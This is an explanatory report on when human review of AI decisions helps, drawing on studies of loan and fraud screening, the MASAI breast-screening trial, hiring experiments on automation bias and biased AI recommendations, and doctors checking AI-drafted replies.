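Most of the systems in the 2024 analysis predate today's generative AI, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the overall shortfall disappeared when Vaccaro and colleagues looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023. Later work by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone makes it less likely that the shortfall has gone away. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), they used AI agents to find and code 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experiments measured the AI alone, and the researchers' own checks of the agents' work were small. Results also varied too much between experiments for either average to predict what will happen at a particular bank.

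*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) uses a mathematical model to offer one explanation of why an AI can do better alone than with a human reviewer. The reviewer and the AI often rely on some of the same information, such as an applicant's income. A reviewer who does not allow for this overlap counts the income twice, once in their own judgement and once in the AI's. In the model, a reviewer who combined the information perfectly would always improve on the AI's decisions, but once the AI is capable enough, it does better without a reviewer who double-counts.

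These results count against having a person check everything once the AI is the stronger of the two, but they are less informative about dividing the work. In an exploratory finding from the 2026 analysis, combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. A radiology experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Rajpurkar also supports dividing the work. They concluded that, unless radiologists can correct their mistakes in using AI predictions, it is best to give each case either to a radiologist or to the AI, and rarely to a radiologist with AI assistance.

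### A rule for a single case

To divide the work, a deployer needs to decide case by case. Let *p* be the chance that the AI is wrong about a case, *L* the harm of a missed error, *M* the harm of a wrongful override and *r* the cost of a review. A review prevents harm worth *p* × *c* × *L* on average, and causes harm worth (1 − *p*) × *w* × *M*. It is worthwhile when the difference exceeds its cost:

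*p* × *c* × *L* − (1 − *p*) × *w* × *M* > *r*

Rearranging gives a threshold for *p*:

*p* > (*r* + *w* × *M*) / (*c* × *L* + *w* × *M*)

For example, suppose a review costs €5, a missed error does €2,000 of harm and a wrongful override does €500. With a catch rate of 60% and a wrongful override rate of 1%, the threshold is 10 / 1,205, or about 0.83%, so a person should see any case with more than about a 1 in 120 chance of error. Half of the €10 in the numerator is the reviewer's time, and the other half is the expected harm from wrongful overrides.

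The threshold depends heavily on the cost of a missed error, and rises to 8% if that cost is €200. With the original error cost, halving the catch rate to 30% roughly doubles the threshold to 1.65%. A deployer whose reviewers catch few errors should therefore send them fewer cases or, better, find out why.

Review can also be worthwhile when it increases the number of errors, if the errors it corrects do more harm than the ones it introduces. With the better model and a 60% catch rate, reviewing all 10,000 decisions raises the number of errors from 100 to 139. At the costs above, correcting 60 errors saves €120,000, while the 99 wrongful overrides cost €49,500 and the reviews cost €50,000. The lender still gains €20,500, because a missed error does four times as much harm as a wrongful override. With a 40% catch rate, it would lose €19,500.

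An organization can get better results by choosing which decisions people review. Suppose it makes 10,000 decisions, 100 of them wrong, and can pick out 1,000 that contain 60 of the errors. Even if reviewers catch only 40% of the errors they see, reviewing just these cases corrects 24 errors and wrongly changes about nine correct decisions, which leaves 85 errors. If they also reviewed the other 9,000, they would correct 16 more errors but wrongly change about 90 more correct decisions.

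Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, tested ways of dividing cases between people and an AI in an online fact-checking experiment. The best policy let the AI decide the cases where its confidence was high and sent the uncertain ones to people. Showing those people the AI's prediction barely improved the results.

The rule's results depend on who estimates *L*. A lender that counts only its own losses will treat a wrongful refusal as some lost interest, even though the applicant may lose a home or a business, so few refusals would seem worth reviewing. Legal rules such as Article 22 of the GDPR limit how far a lender can act on such an estimate, and a lender that uses Claude must have a person review every credit recommendation, whatever the formula gives.

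### Selective review in breast screening

Sweden's Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial, or MASAI, tested selective review on nearly 106,000 women between April 2021 and December 2022. In European screening programmes, two radiologists normally read each scan. The trial randomly assigned half the women to have their scans read this way and half to have AI determine how many radiologists read them.

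The software gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each scan that scored from 1 to 9, and two read each scan that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas on scans that scored 8 or more, but the radiologists were told to look at the scan before turning on the marks. Scans that the software failed to analyse went through standard double reading.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the workload and the cancers found. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and Josefsson, 2026) reported the final results.

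| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Scan readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Only 7.2% of scans in the AI group scored 10, so radiologists did 44.2% fewer readings. They still found 29% more cancers and called back almost the same number of healthy women.

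Some cancers found at screening might never have caused harm, so finding more of them does not prove that the screening is better. The trial's main measure was therefore interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round. The trial was designed to show that the AI procedure was at most 20% worse on this measure, and it succeeded, but it did not show that the procedure was better. The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more.

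Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reported "fewer missed cancer cases", 82 with AI support against 93 without it, but chance could easily explain that difference. Chance is a less likely explanation for the rise in sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening found (*p* = 0.031).

MASAI is good evidence that a deployer can cut human reading by almost half without losing accuracy. It does not support releasing results that nobody has read, because at least one radiologist still read every scan. It also does not show how much of the gain came from sorting the scans, since the radiologists also saw the risk scores and the marks. The researchers intended the scores to make radiologists quicker to suspect cancer in high-risk scans and slower to suspect it in low-risk ones.

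The radiologists' judgement also mattered most for the scans the software rated riskiest. It flagged 655 scans as extra-high risk. The radiologists had instructions to call these women back unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they called back only 38.9% of them. Automating those call-backs would have sent about 400 more women for further tests.

### Borderline loans

Banks select loan applications for review in a similar way. *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), from HIIG, a German institute that studies the internet and society, describes a traffic-light system. Green means approval and red means refusal, and front-desk staff have no authority to change either. A yellow application goes to a risk analyst, who examines the applicant's finances and decides.

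One adviser said he did not expect some parents on parental leave to qualify for a mortgage until a caseworker agreed to process their application manually. A person can understand that their drop in income is temporary. HIIG notes that most of these systems still use fixed if-then rules and that adaptive AI is not yet widespread in credit assessment. Its evidence comes from interviews, so it does not show whether the analysts' loans performed better than the system's choices would have.

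*Rise of the Machines* reports a car-lending experiment in which loans randomly assigned to an algorithm had 10.2% higher profits and 6.8% lower default rates than loans assigned to human underwriters. People matched the algorithm on simple, low-risk loans but did worse on riskier and more complex ones, so a yellow signal probably picks out many of the applications that people handle worst.

In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) studied a company in China that lends to small businesses. It automated all its decisions in 2021, then brought loan officers back in 2023 after a cap on interest rates had made the AI model refuse too many applicants. The officers see the AI's recommendation on every application, talk to the applicant and the company's customer officer for about half an hour, and then decide.

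On loans approved in 2024, the officers' terms earned less than the researchers estimated the AI's terms would have, by an average of 0.5% of the loan amount. The median difference was close to zero, and the officers did better on 52% of the loans, but large losses on a minority of loans pulled down the average. These results don't show whether employing the officers was worthwhile. The AI had recommended refusing 61% of the loans, and the researchers' main estimate assumes that the company would have made them anyway, on the AI's terms. The sample also leaves out everyone the officers turned down.

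Differences between loans are a better guide to which ones to refer. Officers added more value when they recorded information that the model lacked, such as a borrower's relations with suppliers or a son's willingness to help pay the interest. They added less when the borrower also had loans elsewhere or when the officer did not know the borrower's industry. An earlier experiment, *Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019), fits this pattern. It gave a random half of its lenders a slider for adjusting a machine-generated credit score. According to Chen and colleagues, the extra discretion reduced credit risk, especially for private clients without social media accounts, about whom a machine presumably knew less.

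To decide which loans a person should see, a lender needs to consider both the chance that the AI is wrong and the chance that a reviewer would catch the error. A reviewer's chance of catching it is probably high when they can phone the applicant and learn why income fell, and low when the file is merely complicated. A lender could refer applications that a phone call could clarify even at a modest chance of error, and require more specialised reviewers for complicated files.

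Referral can also treat groups of applicants unequally. A model is often uncertain about people on whom it has little data, so those applicants may wait longer and depend more on an individual analyst's judgement. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) warns that analysts may treat protected groups worse than the model alone would. They may refuse applicants whom the model would have approved with some uncertainty, and those refusals may correlate with race or sex. The argument uses scenarios, not measured decisions, but a lender can check for this pattern by comparing overrides across groups.

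### Fraud alerts

When a bank screens for fraud, software scores each payment as it arrives, lets most through, and holds those above a set score until an analyst or the customer confirms them. Analysts typically start with payments that have high scores and large amounts, in effect ranking them by the probability of fraud (*p*) times the loss if it occurs (*L*).

Suppose that 100 of 100,000 payments are fraudulent and the software holds 500 payments, including 80 of the fraudulent ones. The other 420 holds are mistakes, an error rate of 84%, so it is worth having people review the held payments. The reviews need to be quick because the customer cannot pay until someone releases the money. The 99,500 payments that went through contain 20 frauds, a rate of 0.02%, which is too low to justify reviewing them all.

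The bank will hear about many of the 20 because customers notice missing money. A lender's records, however, contain no evidence that a refusal was a mistake, because the refused applicant never has the chance to repay.

### Errors the system is confident about

If a system refers only the cases it is uncertain about, reviewers will not see the errors it makes with high confidence. For example, a credit model may give an excellent score to an applicant with forged payslips because the forged income is high and steady. The application then passes without an analyst opening it.

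Reviewers can catch only the errors in the cases referred to them. If those cases contain a share *s* of the AI's errors, and reviewers catch a share *c* of the errors they see, review catches *s* × *c* of all errors. In the lender example, the 1,000 selected decisions contain 60% of the errors, so reviewers who catch 40% of those catch only 24% of the total. Even reviewers who caught every error they saw would miss 40% of all errors.

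Breast screening shows the limit of using AI scores to choose cases for extra review. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares two versions of a commercial model on past scans. The older version gave the top score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, and the newer one to 93.5%. Both gave it to only about 45% of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between a clear screening and the next one. Not all the low scores were errors, because some interval cancers grow quickly and may not have been visible on the earlier scan. But under MASAI's rules, one person instead of two would have read a scan that showed a visible cancer and scored below 10.

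A second AI that checks the first can also miss errors. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, studied systems in which one model answers a question and another, the verifier, scores the answer. The verifier may pass an answer that uses figures from the wrong year. In a test on questions about financial reports, simple rules that released answers with consistently high scores either exceeded the 5% limit on errors or automated at most 1.3% of the tasks. Cho and Sun also show mathematically that raising the pass mark does not necessarily lower the error rate among the answers that pass.

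### Fixed triggers and random samples

One remedy is a fixed trigger, a rule that sends a case to a person however confident the system is. A lender might have an analyst read every refusal, every loan above €50,000 and every application from a business less than a year old. MASAI used the broadest possible trigger because a radiologist read every scan, but no equivalent rule sends all of a bank's green applications to a person.

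The threshold rule can help set such a trigger. In the fraud example, an unflagged payment has about a 0.02% chance of being fraudulent. If the review cost, catch rate and cost of wrongful overrides are the same as in the loan example, reviewing an unflagged payment becomes worthwhile once the possible loss exceeds about €83,000. The bank could therefore have an analyst look at every payment above that amount, flagged or not. This assumes that fraud is as common among large unflagged payments as among small ones, which the bank would have to check.

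A trigger based on the AI's score can catch cases that human reviewers missed. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a study in which scans above a preset risk score went to a consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had selected them. Two radiologists had already read each scan without seeing the AI's results, so they could also find cancers that the AI scored low. Without those readings, the trigger would miss the AI's confident errors because no one would review low-scoring scans.

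Fixed triggers catch only problems that someone has foreseen. A random sample of the cases that nobody would otherwise review can reveal unexpected problems, such as forged payslips in applications from long-established customers. Two of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed already add such a sample to their selective review.

Random sampling prevents little harm directly, but it lets the lender estimate how many errors are getting through. If the lender samples 5% of its 9,000 unselected decisions, reviewers read 450 files that contain about two errors. If they catch 40% of errors, they will probably correct one at most. But if a reviewer examines 300 randomly chosen decisions and finds no errors, the lender can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the unselected decisions are wrong. This holds only if the reviewer reliably recognises errors, and the lender has to measure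 that separately.

Cho and Sun use sampling before deployment to decide what the system may release without review. Experts grade a pilot sample of answers that passed the verifier under various settings, each combining a passing score with a limit on the number of attempts. Cho and Sun then use a statistical test to approve only the settings with few enough errors. For a single setting and a maximum error rate of 5%, 59 correct answers out of 59 would be enough for 95% confidence, because a system with a 5% error rate would do that well less than 5% of the time. Testing many settings requires more evidence, since one of them may look good by luck.

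On the financial questions, the share of tasks that the system could handle alone rose from 2.5% to 24.17% as the experts marked more answers, and about 1.2% of the released answers were wrong. Experts still had to do three-quarters of the work, but a lender would know that the other quarter met its standard. The guarantee holds only while the models stay the same and the new tasks resemble the pilot ones. A deployer needs a new sample after a model update or a change in its customers.

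Reviewing samples can also reveal new triggers. If three of the errors in a month's sample involve payslips from the same payroll company, the lender can send every application with payslips from that company to an analyst and prevent far more errors than it found in the sample.

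## Why reviewers follow wrong advice in hiring and lending

Sending the right cases to a reviewer doesn't prevent harm if the reviewer accepts the AI's mistakes. One reason reviewers do this is automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated systems. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the strength of this bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are held accountable for the result.

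### Wrong advice and missing warnings

Automation bias can make a reviewer act on wrong advice. A loan officer may refuse a sound applicant because the model recommended refusal, or a recruiter may interview the top-ranked candidate despite a weak work sample. The bias can also make a reviewer miss something the system did not flag. The loan officer may approve an application with forged payslips because no warning appeared, or the recruiter may never open the application that the tool ranked 200th.

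Wrong advice at least gives the reviewer a specific claim to check against the file. When the system flags nothing, the reviewer has to search the whole file without knowing what to look for or whether there is anything to find. A reviewer who carefully checks every warning may be good at rejecting false ones and still miss problems the system didn't flag.

The main experiments in hiring and lending test how people respond to wrong advice. Much of the research on missed problems comes from studies of people searching images, and studies of clinicians have looked at both kinds of error.

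### How a recommendation changes the review

Anchoring is the tendency to rely too heavily on the first figure or suggestion one sees. Suppose a loan officer would let an applicant borrow €20,000 without seeing a model's recommendation. If she sees the model's figure of €35,000 first, she may only reduce it to €30,000. She has looked at the evidence and thinks of the number as her own, but it is €10,000 higher than the limit she would have set without the model.

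*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which anchoring grew stronger when people had less time. It also notes that people who correct pre-filled answers tend to make the same mistakes as each other, while people who start from scratch make more random ones. Agreement between two loan officers who have both seen the €35,000 is therefore weak evidence that they are right.

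Reviewers may also check less closely after a run of correct outputs. A reviewer who has found nothing wrong in 50 files has some reason to read the 51st less closely, because the system's record is evidence about its next output. But if the 50 files were routine, they are weak evidence of how the system handles an unusual one. In one study that Beck and colleagues cite, people relied more on a system and made more errors when they saw its strengths before its weaknesses.

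Beck and colleagues tested this in the experiment that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites on automation bias. They asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse-gas figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves to control the errors. Each participant checked ten figures against the original tables. The first three were all correct for half the participants and all wrong for the other half. Everyone then saw the same seven figures, four of them wrong.

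The first three figures made no meaningful difference to how people handled the other seven. This counts against the idea that a system's first few outputs settle a reviewer's opinion of it. But an experiment with only three early figures can't show what months of correct outputs would do.

Participants marked fewer of the AI's figures as incorrect when doing so took more effort. Half could simply mark a figure as incorrect, while the other half also had to enter the right one. The second group missed more of the AI's errors but also changed fewer correct figures. Their accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the first group, and the difference disappeared when the researchers controlled for participants' characteristics.

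Many review screens probably have a similar effect. For example, a loan officer can accept the model's recommendation with one click but has to write a justification to override it. Beck and colleagues raise this example as a question for future research. If the AI is seldom wrong, requiring a justification might reduce total errors by discouraging needless overrides, but the AI errors left uncorrected may be the expensive ones.

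Participants' attitudes to AI mattered too. Of those who had answered a survey a week earlier, the half who were more sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate, although they also changed more correct figures. Their scepticism helped because four of the seven figures were wrong. If only one in 100 had been wrong, they could easily have done worse than people who trusted the AI.

Some of the missed errors probably had little to do with trust. Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of the errors that took knowledge of the reporting rules to spot. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no difference, perhaps because it was only £0.75, or because people who don't know a rule can't apply it by trying harder. The experiment had no group that worked without AI suggestions, so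 it can't show how many mistakes the suggestions caused.

### When errors are rare

People also miss more errors when errors are rare, even if no system is advising them. Wolfe and colleagues showed this with visual search, in which people look for a target in an image. People missed 7% of targets when 50% of images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. If reviewers behaved the same way, an equal drop in how often errors occur would reduce the share they catch from 93% to 70%.

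Training does not remove the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found it in radiologists and airport security staff. According to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, only three or four in every 1,000 women screened for breast cancer in North America have the disease. The scan stays on the screen until the radiologist moves on, as a loan file stays open until the officer closes it, so having time to look is not enough to prevent misses.

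Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that some misses come from a habit of answering "absent" too quickly. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes most misses to drifting attention, based on an experiment with 60 members of the public. Both explanations are plausible for a reviewer who has approved 200 files in a row. The effect is also hard to remove. Wolfe's group tried seven changes, and only one helped people find more rare targets, but it also increased false alarms, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*.

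This is why a lender's reviewers may catch a smaller share of errors when its model improves. How large the effect is in lending is uncertain, because these experiments used images. A weapon in a scanned bag is recognisable once someone looks at it, but a wrongly refused loan may look like any other refusal. Loan officers might therefore miss more than 30% of the errors even if they paid full attention.

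The rarity of errors in real work also matters when interpreting experiments on AI advice. Participants in Beck and colleagues' study saw a wrong figure in at least four of ten tables, far more often than most working reviewers would. They may therefore have caught a larger share of errors than a deployer could expect its own reviewers to catch, even for errors of similar difficulty.

### Biased recommendations in hiring

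Employers often expect a human reviewer to catch discrimination by a hiring tool. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested this at the University of Washington with 528 participants and 16 occupations, half of them high-status (such as nurse practitioner) and half low-status (such as housekeeper).

In each round, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Four of the candidates were about equally qualified. Two of these were white, and the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic, depending on the group the researchers had assigned the participant to. The fifth candidate was unqualified, and the researchers discarded any round in which a participant chose that person. In the remaining rounds, participants chose three of the four qualified candidates, so they always picked two people from one racial group and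 one from the other.

Participants saw no AI recommendations in the first round. In the other three, presented in random order, the simulated AI was neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. The moderate bias either matched or reversed the preference for white candidates that the researchers had measured in three real language models. The severely biased AI recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other.

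The table shows the estimated share of rounds in which participants chose two white candidates and one other.

| AI recommendations | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Neutral | 49% | 54% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Moderate bias towards the other group | 25% | 23% |
| Severe bias towards white candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Severe bias towards the other group | 9% | 14% |

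Without AI, participants showed no significant racial preference. With moderate bias, the AI favoured one group in roughly three-quarters of rounds, and so did the participants. The differences from no AI or neutral AI were statistically significant in five of the eight comparisons for moderate bias and in all comparisons for severe bias. When the AI recommended only non-white candidates for high-status jobs, even participants who rated its recommendations as poor were 44.6% less likely to favour white candidates than they had been without AI.

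Half the participants took an implicit association test before choosing candidates, and the rest took it afterwards. The test measures how quickly people link two ideas, in this case race and social status. Participants who took it first chose candidates who did not fit the stereotype, such as Black candidates for high-status jobs, about 13% more often. The overall pattern was statistically significant, but none of the individual comparisons was. The test may have made people's choices less stereotyped without making them any more independent of the AI.

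The four candidates were about equally good, so participants could follow the AI without making a worse choice. Someone who must reject one of the four may reasonably let a recommendation decide which. The AI also never recommended the unqualified candidate, so the experiment doesn't show that people would pick a worse candidate on the AI's recommendation.

Ties between candidates are common in hiring, and a tool that breaks them by race discriminates even if every person it recommends can do the job. A manager filling one vacancy may see a defensible shortlist. The bias becomes visible only when someone compares many shortlists, which a reviewer who sees one case at a time cannot do.

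The results probably apply best to the first screening of applications. Wilson and colleagues chose the time limit, about a minute for each qualified candidate, to match the pace of real résumé screening. A manager who interviews 12 finalists learns much more about each of them and will less often have to choose between candidates who seem equally qualified.

### Bankers and recruiters who overrode the AI

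Professionals in a European study followed the AI much less. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) describes the study, run mainly by researchers at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service. They recruited 1,411 human-resources (HR) and banking professionals in Italy and Germany and paid them according to the quality of their choices.

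Members of the public had already played the applicants. They did as many sums as they could in five minutes to simulate doing a job. They also received money that tripled in value and decided how much to pay back, as if repaying a loan. HR staff earned more if the person they hired had done more sums, and bankers earned more if their borrower had paid back more.

Each professional chose between two applicants 12 times, based on gender, age, nationality, education, income and an interview score. About a third had no AI. Another third had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The rest had a "generic" AI that used both and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told participants which AI they had and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

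Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, the professionals chose the higher-rated one only about 55% of the time, which is close to chance. They were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one. Most of them would have earned significantly more by following either AI every time, so their overrides did more harm than good by the experiment's measure.

These overrides also failed to remove discrimination. Without AI, the professionals tended to favour women over men and Germans over Italians. The fair AI removed the preference for women but not the one for Germans. With the generic AI, the professionals favoured men and still favoured Germans over Italians.

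Advice that reviewers often override can still reverse a gender preference if it consistently favours one gender. Suppose the AI recommends the man in each of 100 pairs, each made up of a man and a woman who are equally suitable. Without AI, reviewers would have chosen 48 men and 52 women. If the AI's advice changes their minds in five cases, they choose 53 men and 47 women, so the result favours men even though reviewers overrode the AI 47 times.

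The professionals overrode the AI partly to suit their own preferences, but counteracting its bias would have required overriding it mainly where gender or nationality had affected its advice. Gaudeul and colleagues report that participants were more likely to follow the generic AI when its advice matched their preferences, and overrode the fair AI to choose applicants they preferred. German and Italian participants each said they preferred applicants of their own nationality. These preferences influenced choices about equally whether participants had the generic AI, the fair AI or no AI.

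Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, a reluctance to accept an algorithm's advice, and report finding no automation bias. Reviewers in the Washington experiment failed differently, by copying the AI's bias. The European professionals used their own judgement but didn't direct it at the AI's faults.

This weakens the case for treating disagreement as proof of a good review, as Colorado's rules partly do. An employer with reviewers like these could produce hundreds of decisions that differed from the tool's output. Those decisions would show that staff felt free to disagree, but it might still be turning away women because of the tool.

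One likely reason the two experiments had different results is that the European professionals had more grounds for making their own judgments. They compared applicants who differed in visible ways, and before they started, they had stated which characteristics they preferred. The Washington participants chose in a hurry among nearly equal candidates, so they had little basis for disagreeing with the AI. The researchers had also warned some of the European professionals about the AI. No one has shown which of these differences mattered most.

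The lending half of the study differed from a bank's real work. The bankers saw six facts about each applicant and couldn't ask for a payslip or make a phone call, and the "loan" was a game in which borrowers could keep the money without penalty. Some of the distrust may also have been reasonable. In follow-up interviews with 13 volunteers, participants doubted that an AI could rate an interview, and they asked for more guidance on when to override it.

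### Better AI and less effort

Reviewers may also put in less effort as the AI improves. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* explains this with a simple model in which a reviewer can either accept the AI's answer or work to find the right one. In the model, the reviewer checks a case only when the chance that the AI is wrong is greater than the effort of checking divided by the value to the reviewer of a correct decision.

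Suppose the effort of checking a case is worth 10% of the value of a correct decision. If the AI has a 12% chance of being wrong on each case, the reviewer checks them all and corrects every error. If a better AI has an 8% chance, the reviewer checks none and 8% of the final decisions are wrong, so improving the AI has made the decisions worse. A perfect AI would bring the errors back to zero, so in this model the final decisions are worst when the AI is somewhere between useless and perfect.

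The model assumes that checking always reveals the right answer, which is rarely true for loans or job applicants. It is more useful for explaining how reviewers weigh the effort of checking against their own reward, which may not reflect the harm to the applicant.

Dell'Acqua tested the idea by paying 181 professional recruiters their usual rates to assess 44 applications each for a software job. He told them to judge only mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey of adult skills that had tested people's maths, so he knew how good each applicant was. He randomly gave recruiters either no AI or one of three AIs, and told those with an AI how accurate it was.

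The table gives his estimates for the 32 applications that counted. The accuracy of the AIs is approximate.

| | No AI | Weaker AI | Better AI | Near-perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the AI alone | – | 75% | 85% | Over 99% |
| Accuracy of the recruiters | 72% | 75% | 74% | 85% |
| Seconds per application | 20 | 30 | 19 | 19 |

The study offers only thin evidence for its best-known finding, that recruiters did worse with the better AI than with the weaker one. The gap in accuracy was one percentage point, which chance could easily explain (*p* = 0.52). On a second measure, which also accounted for recruiters' confidence, the gap was borderline statistically significant.

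The difference in time is much clearer. Recruiters with the better AI spent about as long on each application as those with no AI, while those with the weaker AI spent about ten seconds longer. The weaker AI made people take more care, so the difference doesn't quite show that good AI makes people lazy. The extra time fell from 12 seconds in the first half of the scored applications to eight in the second, although accuracy held up.

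Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same data. The better AI alone was right about 85% of the time, but recruiters who made the final decision with its advice were right only 74% of the time, so Collins would take people out of simple prediction tasks. He also doubts that the accuracy result would replicate. The descriptions of the two AIs differed in several words as well as in the percentage, so it is unclear which difference the recruiters reacted to.

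The figures support Collins's point that the recruiters deferred too little. Their accuracy was 11 points below the better AI's, so they must have changed at least one in eight of its correct recommendations to wrong ones, and more if they also caught some of its errors. Even with an AI they knew was right more than 99% of the time, they were right in only 85% of cases, which implies that they wrongly overrode it in about 15%.

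So reviewers can spend little time on a case and still override the AI too often. A deployer cannot assume that reviewers who disagree with the AI are reading the files. The experiment is probably weaker evidence of how accurate recruiters are in their normal work, because recruiters rarely judge maths ability from a short biography and seldom know how often the AI is right.

### Whether experts trust AI less

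Much of the evidence for automation bias comes from people with little at stake. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that five of the studies reporting the bias had used workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. These workers earn more by finishing quickly, and the tasks had nothing to do with their jobs. Three studies in which experts did tasks like those in their own work found much weaker evidence of the bias, and four found none.

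This is a good reason not to apply results from online workers directly to loan officers. But experts differ from online workers in knowledge, motivation and familiarity with the task, and there are too few studies to separate these causes. The survey suggests that a lack of incentive explains much of the bias. A bonus had no effect in Beck and colleagues' study, but it was small, and only the top tenth of participants could win it.

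Experience does not guarantee better decisions either. In Dell'Acqua's experiment, the near-perfect AI raised accuracy by 17 percentage points among less experienced recruiters but only 11 among more experienced ones, apparently because the experienced recruiters relied more on their own judgement. With the weaker AI, the experienced recruiters were the ones who improved. These subgroups were small, but the pattern makes sense, since relying on one's own judgement helps when the AI is often wrong but does harm when it is nearly always right.

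Wilson and colleagues found no sign that people with hiring experience were better at resisting biased recommendations. That analysis was exploratory, and participants most often reported having a small amount of experience, so it is weak evidence about career recruiters.

Working conditions could make experts more or less reliable than they are in experiments. A loan officer can often phone an applicant, which none of these experiments allowed. But the experiments lasted about an hour at most, and Beck and colleagues acknowledge that their ten tables may have been too few to reveal fatigue. A claims examiner who reviews 200 files a day has far more time to get tired and, if the AI is good, far fewer errors to find.

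Employees also have to consider what their employer wants, while participants in an experiment can disagree with the AI without annoying a manager. In interviews after the European study, participants saw their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. If a bank tells its loan officers that the model reflects its lending policy, they will probably follow it more than 55% of the time, including when it discriminates.

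## Which AI errors clinicians catch and which they miss

Doctors who review AI output should be better at rejecting wrong advice than people doing an online task for a small fee, because they usually know the subject well and can lose their licence over a bad mistake. Their results have varied, however. In one simulation doctors missed two-thirds of the planted errors, while radiologists in a New York hospital network found hundreds of blood clots that the software had overlooked. Differences between the tasks probably explain much of this gap.

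### Replies that an AI drafts for doctors

Many American patients write to their doctors through a patient portal, a secure website run by the clinic. More than 100 health systems use generative AI to help doctors answer these messages, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. The AI drafts a reply, and the doctor edits and sends it.

Biro and colleagues tested this arrangement in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (2025). They gave 20 practising primary care doctors from the Baltimore-Washington area 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply. Four of the drafts contained a significant error:

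- a typo in the name of a medication
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug

PcMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* tested 20 doctors on four AI errors. The average doctor missed about two-thirds of them, though one doctor caught all four. At least 13 doctors missed each error, and only five flagged a child's emergency.

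Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent each flawed draft unedited. At least 65% missed each error, so at least a fifth of the doctors edited each draft but left the error in. A clinic that treated edits as proof of careful review would have counted these doctors as careful.

In a survey after the task, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the AI's performance, 75% considered the drafts safe to use, and 70% thought they were accurate. Nearly all found the drafts helpful, and 80% said the drafts reduced their mental workload. Biro and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less vigilant because most drafts were sound. If so, their trust was partly reasonable, since 14 of the 18 drafts had no planted error, but it may have made them more likely to miss the errors in the other four.

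The simulation was small, and a doctor may take less care over a fictional patient. No group wrote replies without AI, so nobody knows how many doctors would have missed the child's emergency without it. Clinicians also seem to use drafts differently in real work. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in real pilots used few of the drafts and had to edit nearly all of them before sending. They could ignore a bad draft and write their own reply. Frequent editing is only mildly reassuring, though, because many doctors in the simulation edited a draft but left its error in.

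### A chatbot's diagnosis

Doctors can also make mistakes when they have to diagnose the patient themselves. In *Trust or Verify*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) planned a randomised trial of doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in how language models work and how to evaluate their output. The results appeared in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*.

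The 44 doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the doctors received the unmodified recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of each group consulted the recommendations. Three doctors who did not know which group a participant was in then graded the reasoning behind each diagnosis, including the evidence for and against it and the proposed next steps.

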